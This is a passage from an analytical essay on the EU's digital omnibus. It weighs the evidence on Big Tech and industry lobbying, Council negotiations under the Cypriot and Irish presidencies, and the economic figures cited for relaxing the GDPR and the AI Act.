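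Google's and the Commission's proposals would both let companies refuse more requests for personal data, but on different grounds. Google's test depends on the company's costs, while the Commission's depends on the person's motives. A worker who requests a short file in order to sue an employer might fail the Commission's test but pass Google's. Someone who requests a huge file purely out of concern for privacy might pass the Commission's test but fail Google's. The proposals therefore match only loosely, although the groups present Google as a force behind the change.

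The German government is a more likely source, because it had argued for this change in its own position paper. The Observatory and LobbyControl say that Big Tech was behind the German proposals. They show that Google lobbied the German government on the same provision, but the wording they quote from Google does not contain the idea of abuse. Germany may have listened to Google and then chosen different wording, or it may have had other reasons for its proposal.

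The change can harm workers whether or not Google inspired it. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, dismissed by automated systems, used the right of access to demand their work records and won in court in 2023. Ola had argued that their requests were an abuse, the same ground that the Commission wanted to write into law. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, which netzpolitik.org summarises under *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

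### Meetings behind closed doors

Minutes of what lobbyists and officials told each other would be better evidence than matching texts, but the public record is limited. The Commission reports that it held many bilateral meetings on the digital package and a "reality check", a session where it invites organisations to describe how rules work in practice. In *By invitation only*, a study for Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) criticise such sessions because the Commission alone decides who attends. For the first omnibus, which cut companies' sustainability duties, a closed roundtable replaced a public consultation. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations present represented business, and the researchers needed 17 months to obtain the attendance list.

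In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the Commission's handling of earlier omnibus laws. That finding does not cover the digital omnibus, for which the Commission did hold public consultations. But the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that its amendments to the AI Act were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. The registration change seems to contradict this, because the Commission could have kept the duty and shortened the entry, as the legislators chose to do.

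### The replies

DigitalEurope (2026) answered the two groups in February, objecting above all to being treated as a mouthpiece for Big Tech. It said that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies in sectors from manufacturing to healthcare and energy. Every member has one vote, and all corporate members pay the same fee. DigitalEurope described its work on the omnibus as an effort to make the rules workable and legally certain for industries such as machinery and medical technology. It added that its GDPR proposals clarify existing concepts without removing core safeguards.

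The objection to the label is fair, because the two groups print DigitalEurope's demands under the heading "Big Tech's lobby position". Equal votes do not guarantee equal influence, but the groups offer no evidence that Big Tech controls the association. Their case does not depend on such control, because they use DigitalEurope for four of the eight changes and also cite Big Tech companies, or other associations that represent them, for each of those four. The reply also does not dispute that the Commission's text resembles what DigitalEurope asked for. "Clarify" may be a fair word for some of its GDPR proposals, but not for abolishing the registration of AI systems.

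The Business and Human Rights Centre, which invites companies to respond to criticism of their conduct, approached Google, Meta and Microsoft and lists all three as "No Response". This does not mean they accept the criticism, and their submissions to the Commission are public, but their reply to the criticism is missing.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology policy, denied that Brussels had given in to American pressure. According to Rankin, she said the aim was to help start-ups and smaller firms grow, and that the largest companies had the resources to comply with different rules. The lighter paperwork for smaller firms fits that aim, but companies of every size benefit from the delay and the wider use of sensitive data. Her denial of American pressure also does not address the comparison with lobby papers, most of which companies and associations sent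 to Brussels themselves.

Markeviciute's December 2025 opinion piece for Euronews, *Europe has both a competitiveness and a fantasy-thinking problem*, calls it intellectually dishonest to attribute the omnibus to American pressure and lobbying when Draghi had repeatedly asked for the same reforms. In his September speech, Draghi called simplifying the GDPR one of European companies' clearest demands and urged postponing the high-risk rules.

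This is a good argument against the view that only lobbyists wanted the changes. It is weaker as proof that the changes were independent of industry, because Draghi was himself passing on what companies had told him. The passages Markeviciute cites also do not mention registration or the right of access. The article first appeared on EU Tech Loop and discloses that the site's parent organisation, the Consumer Choice Center Europe, had just signed a letter asking for a two-year postponement of the AI Act. The Center has a stake in the outcome and the Observatory campaigns against the omnibus, but neither fact makes Markeviciute's argument or the Observatory's quotations wrong.

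### From the Cypriot to the Irish presidency

The lobbying continued after the Commission published its proposal. In March 2026 Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official. He had heard that the Council, then chaired by Cyprus, was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and he asked for time to discuss it. Duffy (2026) published the email in October in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, an investigation with Bram Vranken of the Observatory.

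By their account, a group of governments led by Cyprus tried in early 2026 to remove the worst parts of the data omnibus. Ireland took over the presidency in July, and many of those parts returned with German support. They write that in some cases the text agreed in October weakened the remaining safeguards further. They also cite a September 2025 speech in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and promised to give AI the training data it needs.

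The email shows that Meta was following the negotiations closely and was worried about losing ground, but not that the conversation took place or that Denmark changed its position. Wildberger's speech could be a sign of lobbying, but he may simply believe that German companies need the data. The governments also did not bring everything back. They left out the new definition of personal data, which DigitalEurope and Microsoft had both lobbied for.

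Others have raised doubts about Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. The Irish Times' *Details of Taoiseach’s correspondence with tech giant Apple withheld on security grounds* (2026) reports that some of the world's largest technology companies lobbied the government on AI and online safety before Ireland's EU presidency began. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that by October a leaked Irish proposal on AI and personal data had added to the criticism, and Google had hosted a reception in Brussels to mark the presidency.

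Scott (2026), in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe’s Digital Agenda is Really Set*, thinks critics are wrong to blame Ireland. A presidency chairs negotiations on laws others have proposed, and Ireland's priorities closely follow those von der Leyen has pursued since 2024. France chaired talks on farm policy in 2022 although it receives the most farm money, and nobody asked it to step aside. Scott also doubts that the Commission simply serves Big Tech, because it is still investigating companies such as Apple and Meta.

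Scott was writing in July, three months before the governments reached their position. Scott's argument explains why Ireland would want a deal on simplification, but not every choice in the text. If Cyprus could remove parts of the proposal and Ireland could restore them, the presidency has some freedom. Ireland was following the agenda it had inherited, as Scott argues, when it restored the Commission's wording. But that doesn't explain the parts of the October text that go further than the Commission did. Those changes must have come from Ireland, other governments such as Germany's, or the companies that lobbied them.

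## The case for simplification and the figures behind it

Companies lobby for good ideas as well as bad ones, so knowing who asked for a change does not settle whether it would help the economy. The economic case for the digital omnibus therefore has to be judged separately. By Draghi's definition of competitiveness, the changes would have to make the European economy more productive, and saving companies money is only part of that.

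### Overlapping laws, late standards and small firms

Supporters of simplification can point to real defects in the rules. *How Brussels writes so many laws*, a post on the European economic policy blog Silicon Continent, cites an analysis by BusinessEurope that Draghi also used. In just 13 EU laws, BusinessEurope found 169 cases in which different laws set requirements on the same issue. The detailed requirements differed in almost a third of these cases and contradicted each other in about one in ten. BusinessEurope has an interest in finding such cases, but no one benefits when a company has to break one requirement to meet another.

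The best argument for delaying the AI Act is that the standards are late. Without them, the provider of a hiring tool would have had to work out for itself by August 2026 how accurate the tool needed to be, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. Start-ups usually lack the lawyers that large companies have for this. Even people who don't think the Act is too strict can accept the argument, since strict duties also work better when companies know what they are. But it justifies a delay only until the standards are ready, whereas the adopted law sets fixed dates.

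The best-researched claim is that compliance burdens small firms most, though nearly all the research concerns the GDPR. Much compliance work costs about the same regardless of a firm's size, so small firms spend a larger share of their revenue on it. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites and found that the law had reduced weekly visits by about 10% after 18 months. The smallest sites and entertainment sites lost the most, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this research, describes the overall costs as smaller than either side's rhetoric suggests, but the heavier burden on small firms as the robust finding.

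On 16 September 2025, a year after his report, Draghi called for "radical simplification" of the GDPR, including the extra rules that member states add to it, arguing that uncertainty over the use of public web data slows the training of AI models (Draghi 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He was more selective about the AI Act: he said its first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", but he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also thought regulators should judge models afterwards, by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks. Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, then said that a pause was "not on the table", according to *Can Brussels change?*, an account of the conference by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk stage two months later.

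Draghi did not estimate what the high-risk rules would cost. Pausing them would not produce an estimate either, because it is hard to learn the drawbacks of duties that no company has to meet. He noted that American developers had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, compared with 15 from Chinese developers and 3 from European ones. The AI Act can explain little of that gap, since none of its duties applied until February 2025, though some developers and investors may have anticipated them. Most of the speech concerned other obstacles, including annual investment needs of nearly €1,200 billion and gas prices almost four times the American level.

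### Supporters who wanted more

Some advocates of lighter rules think the omnibus barely lightens them. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo believes that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the adopted changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. Most of the high-risk duties will still apply, unchanged, from December 2027.

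Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, written before the digital omnibus came out, makes a similar complaint about the Commission's earlier omnibus bills, which cut reporting and extended deadlines but left the substance of the laws alone. Its main example is an American entrepreneur with an AI tutor that adapts lessons to what each child has not yet understood. He said he would not enter the European market because such a product would soon be illegal there. This is an exaggeration, since the Act bans one feature, inferring pupils' emotions, and otherwise treats the tutor as a high-risk system, which its provider may sell after meeting the Act's requirements. Still, those requirements may keep a small company out, and children would then lose a useful product. The article also quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the Commission's original proposal, who now doubts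 whether lawmakers should have regulated AI as a technology at all.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, accused national governments of gutting the data omnibus. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) writes that the governments' draft of May 2026 deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR changes: the new definition of personal data, the new cookie rules and the explicit legal ground for training AI. The draft also dropped the unconditional right to object to such training, which the Commission had offered in exchange as a safeguard. By October the governments had moved back towards the Commission's position on AI training, so part of this complaint is out of date.

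Raposo's point limits the economic case for the omnibus. If the high-risk duties are holding European AI back, delaying them by sixteen months will do little for productivity.

### The €5 billion saving

The Commission estimates that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, traces the figure to a staff document that the Commission published instead of a full impact assessment. Officials added up the savings they could quantify from individual amendments, most of which are negligible. Abolishing registration for providers that exempt their own systems would have saved €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in all. Ending the duty to ensure AI literacy would have saved €222.75 million a year. The legislators kept lighter versions of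 both duties, so businesses will not save the full amounts. The savings from the data omnibus depend on a law that Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted.

Even at face value, the sum is small. The EU has more than 32 million businesses (Bertoncini, 2025, *The EU and its standards*), so €5 billion averages less than €160 each. The companies these laws affect would save more than that, and most others would save nothing.

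The Delors Centre's main objection is that the Commission counted savings but not costs. Authorities may have to spend more on finding unregistered systems, governments that offer AI courses in place of employers have to pay for them, and companies that already prepared for August 2026 may have to adapt again. The Commission replies that its amendments are too targeted to cause significant costs of this kind. But its own guidelines call for an assessment of indirect costs and benefits alongside estimates of savings, and the Commission did not carry one out.

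The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out the benefits of clearer law, which the Commission expects but could not quantify. Whether the law would become clearer is disputed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, expected the proposed definition of personal data to create uncertainty, and German industry associations said new rules on cookies and browser signals would make matters "more complicated". Official estimates can also miss costs that companies bear. Bertoncini recalls that the Commission put the cost of the EU's sustainability reporting law at €4.8 billion for all companies, while a French business association put it at nearly €2 billion a year for French mid-sized companies alone, though it later reduced that figure.

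### 13,000 European acts against 3,500 American ones

Draghi's report contrasts the approximately 13,000 acts that the EU passed between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 pieces of federal legislation and 2,000 resolutions in the United States. Supporters of simplification often repeat this comparison, as in the European Economic and Social Committee's *A way out for our drowning businesses*, but the EU and US figures are not directly comparable.

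*Legislative Output of the European Union* (Ovádek, 2026) shows that most EU legal acts are delegated and implementing acts. These are detailed rules that the Commission typically adopts under powers given by an existing law, much as American federal agencies issue regulations. Figures from the German metal employers' association, reported in osna.fm's *1,456 New Acts Spark Business Outcry*, divide the Commission's 1,456 acts in 2025 into 21 directives, 102 regulations, 137 delegated acts and 1,196 implementing acts. Six years at that rate would produce fewer than 750 directives and regulations, so a total of 13,000 must consist overwhelmingly of lesser acts.

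The American total covers only Congress and leaves out agency rules. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a survey for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 2,441 agency rules and 133 laws for 2025. For 2023, the institute's *The 2026 Unconstitutionality Index* (2026) gives 44 rules for each of 68 laws, or about 3,000 rules. Six years at these rates would produce roughly 15,000 to 18,000 agency rules, more than the EU's whole total. The 3,500 must also include more than enacted laws, perhaps bills that passed only one chamber. Congress passed 313 laws in 2018, its recent peak, and six such years would yield fewer than 1,900.

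A corrected count would still be a poor measure of the burden on companies. Acts range from rules for every employer in Europe to rules for a single product, and an act that repeals a duty adds to the total. When the metal employers criticised the Commission's output, it replied that the number of acts is unrelated to the savings in administrative costs, according to Brussels Report. An EU law can also replace 27 national ones. The number of new laws has not risen steadily either. In *Simplifying EU law*, published in World Commerce Review, the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel counted 14% more legislative proposals in von der Leyen's first term than in her predecessor's, but 13% fewer than in the term before that. BusinessEurope's list of contradictions is far better evidence of bad regulation than any of these totals.

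### The GDPR and the cost of data

In his speech, Draghi said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. The figure matches the first version of *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by economists at MIT, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Microsoft Research. The estimate in the February 2026 revision is 22.4%.

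The economists obtained a global cloud provider's monthly records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computing they did from 2015 to 2021. They compared EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They assumed that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. By this estimate, two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored about 26% less data and did about 15% less computing than they would have without it.

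The economists inferred the cost increase from a model in which firms combine stored data and computing, choosing the cheapest mix at given prices. Firms cannot easily replace one with the other, so a noticeable shift away from data implies a substantial rise in its cost. The economists attributed any shift that cloud prices could not explain to a hidden surcharge that the GDPR put on data, averaging 22.4%. The effect on firms' total variable costs is far smaller because data is a small part of what they spend.

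| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Draghi's number is therefore a fair summary of one result, but a listener could easily mistake it for a rise in the cost of doing business. The economists estimate the extra cost to all EU firms in these industries at €18.1 billion a year, using what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. That is a large sum, but repealing part of the GDPR would recover only part of it.

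Demirer and colleagues exclude multinational companies and do not measure lost innovation or the benefits of privacy. Other research they cite links the GDPR to lower investment in technology ventures and fewer apps. Their data end in 2021, before the boom in generative AI, so the surcharge may matter more to a company that trains models today than to the average software firm in their sample.

Mario Mariniello raises a different objection in Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025). The GDPR requires companies to use no more personal data than they need, so data is bound to cost more than in a country without such a rule. A 20% difference in cost does not show how much comes from clumsy drafting, which lawmakers could fix, and how much from the privacy protection they intended.

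### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The center is an affiliate of ITIF, an American think tank that Big Tech companies help to fund. The estimate concerned the Commission's draft, published three months earlier, which legislators later changed. For instance, they added a way for providers to exempt systems that pose no significant risk.

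The Center for Data Innovation based its €31 billion estimate on a cost study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had helped prepare for the Commission. In September 2021, CEPS researchers objected that the Center had misread the study. Its highest figure, an extra cost of about 17%, applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had none of the required practices in place. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from safer systems. It can't be used to measure what the AI omnibus saves, because the omnibus postpones most of the high-risk duties and abolishes few of them.

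### Trade-offs and larger obstacles

Mariniello accepts that some rules could be changed in ways that benefit everyone. If two laws require separate reports on the same incident, merging the reports saves money without making the public worse off. Other changes shift value from one group to another, such as allowing companies to use pseudonymised data without the GDPR's protections. He objects that the Commission presents these changes as if they also benefited everyone, and that it did the same when it was adding rules. He found no mention of a possible negative effect on growth in the 14 impact assessments he examined for major digital proposals since 2019.

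Protecting people can raise costs. In one experiment Mariniello cites, removing gender bias from AI models used in online retail raised them by 8% to 10%. Lawmakers may think the protection is worth that cost, but they should know about it. Mariniello is equally unconvinced by opponents of deregulation who argue that strict rules offset their costs by making people trust technology. He also questions the AI Act's accuracy requirements, because developers already compete on accuracy. He mainly argues for proper impact assessments, which might well support parts of the omnibus.

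More basically, regulation may not be the main obstacle. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, written for the think tank Carnegie Europe six months before the omnibus, Csernatoni (2025) blames a lack of funding, divided national markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. In 2023, AI companies attracted $8 billion of venture capital in the EU and $68 billion in the United States. Most of her figures come from Draghi's report, so she and Draghi disagree less about the diagnosis than about how much deregulation would help. She asserts that these obstacles outweigh regulation but does not demonstrate it, and she concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors, whether or not it is deserved.

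Two further pieces of evidence support her argument. Mariniello notes that in the European Investment Bank's survey, European companies do not name regulation as their main obstacle to investment, and that most of their compliance costs come from national law, which the omnibus does not change. This is compatible with the survey in Draghi's report, because the 60% of companies that regarded regulation as an obstacle need not have ranked it first. Venture funding for European AI companies also rose before any of the AI omnibus was law, from just over $10 billion in 2024 to around $17.5 billion in 2025, according to Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race*. However, some investors may have been counting on simpler rules, and one group had made its pledge to invest conditional on them.

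### Who would gain

The Observatory and LobbyControl argue that looser rules would mainly strengthen American Big Tech. The Delors Centre shares the concern, reasoning that companies with the most lawyers are best placed to exploit new loopholes. There are solid data on Big Tech's existing dominance, for instance in the cloud market. But neither the Observatory nor the Delors Centre estimates how the gains from the omnibus would be split between large and small companies, or between American and European ones.

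On compliance costs, research on the GDPR is evidence against the claim. Demirer and colleagues found that larger firms faced smaller increases in the cost of data, and a study that Mariniello cites found that markets for web technology became more concentrated after the law took effect. If strict rules helped the biggest companies, relaxing the costly procedures could help their smaller rivals. The AI omnibus does some of this by reserving its lighter paperwork and fines for smaller firms, and it keeps in force the duties that matter most to the largest developers. For the AI omnibus, the Observatory's claim therefore has little support beyond the delay, which applies to both large and small providers.

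The claim is more plausible for the data omnibus. Permission to train AI on personal data is worth most to companies that already hold a lot of it and can pay for the computing. In a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, Meta complains of significant product delays in Europe and of services it never launched there, so it evidently expects to gain from looser rules. But a European start-up that trains a model on public web pages needs the same legal certainty, and European businesses might benefit from services that Meta now withholds. Nobody has measured how these benefits compare with the gains to companies like Meta.

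European companies are divided. According to the Delors Centre, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, warned that the Commission "must avoid creating new advantages for foreign tech incumbents". In March 2025 nearly a hundred industry leaders backed the Alliance's call for investment in European digital infrastructure. Airbus was among them, and four months later it also signed the letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act.
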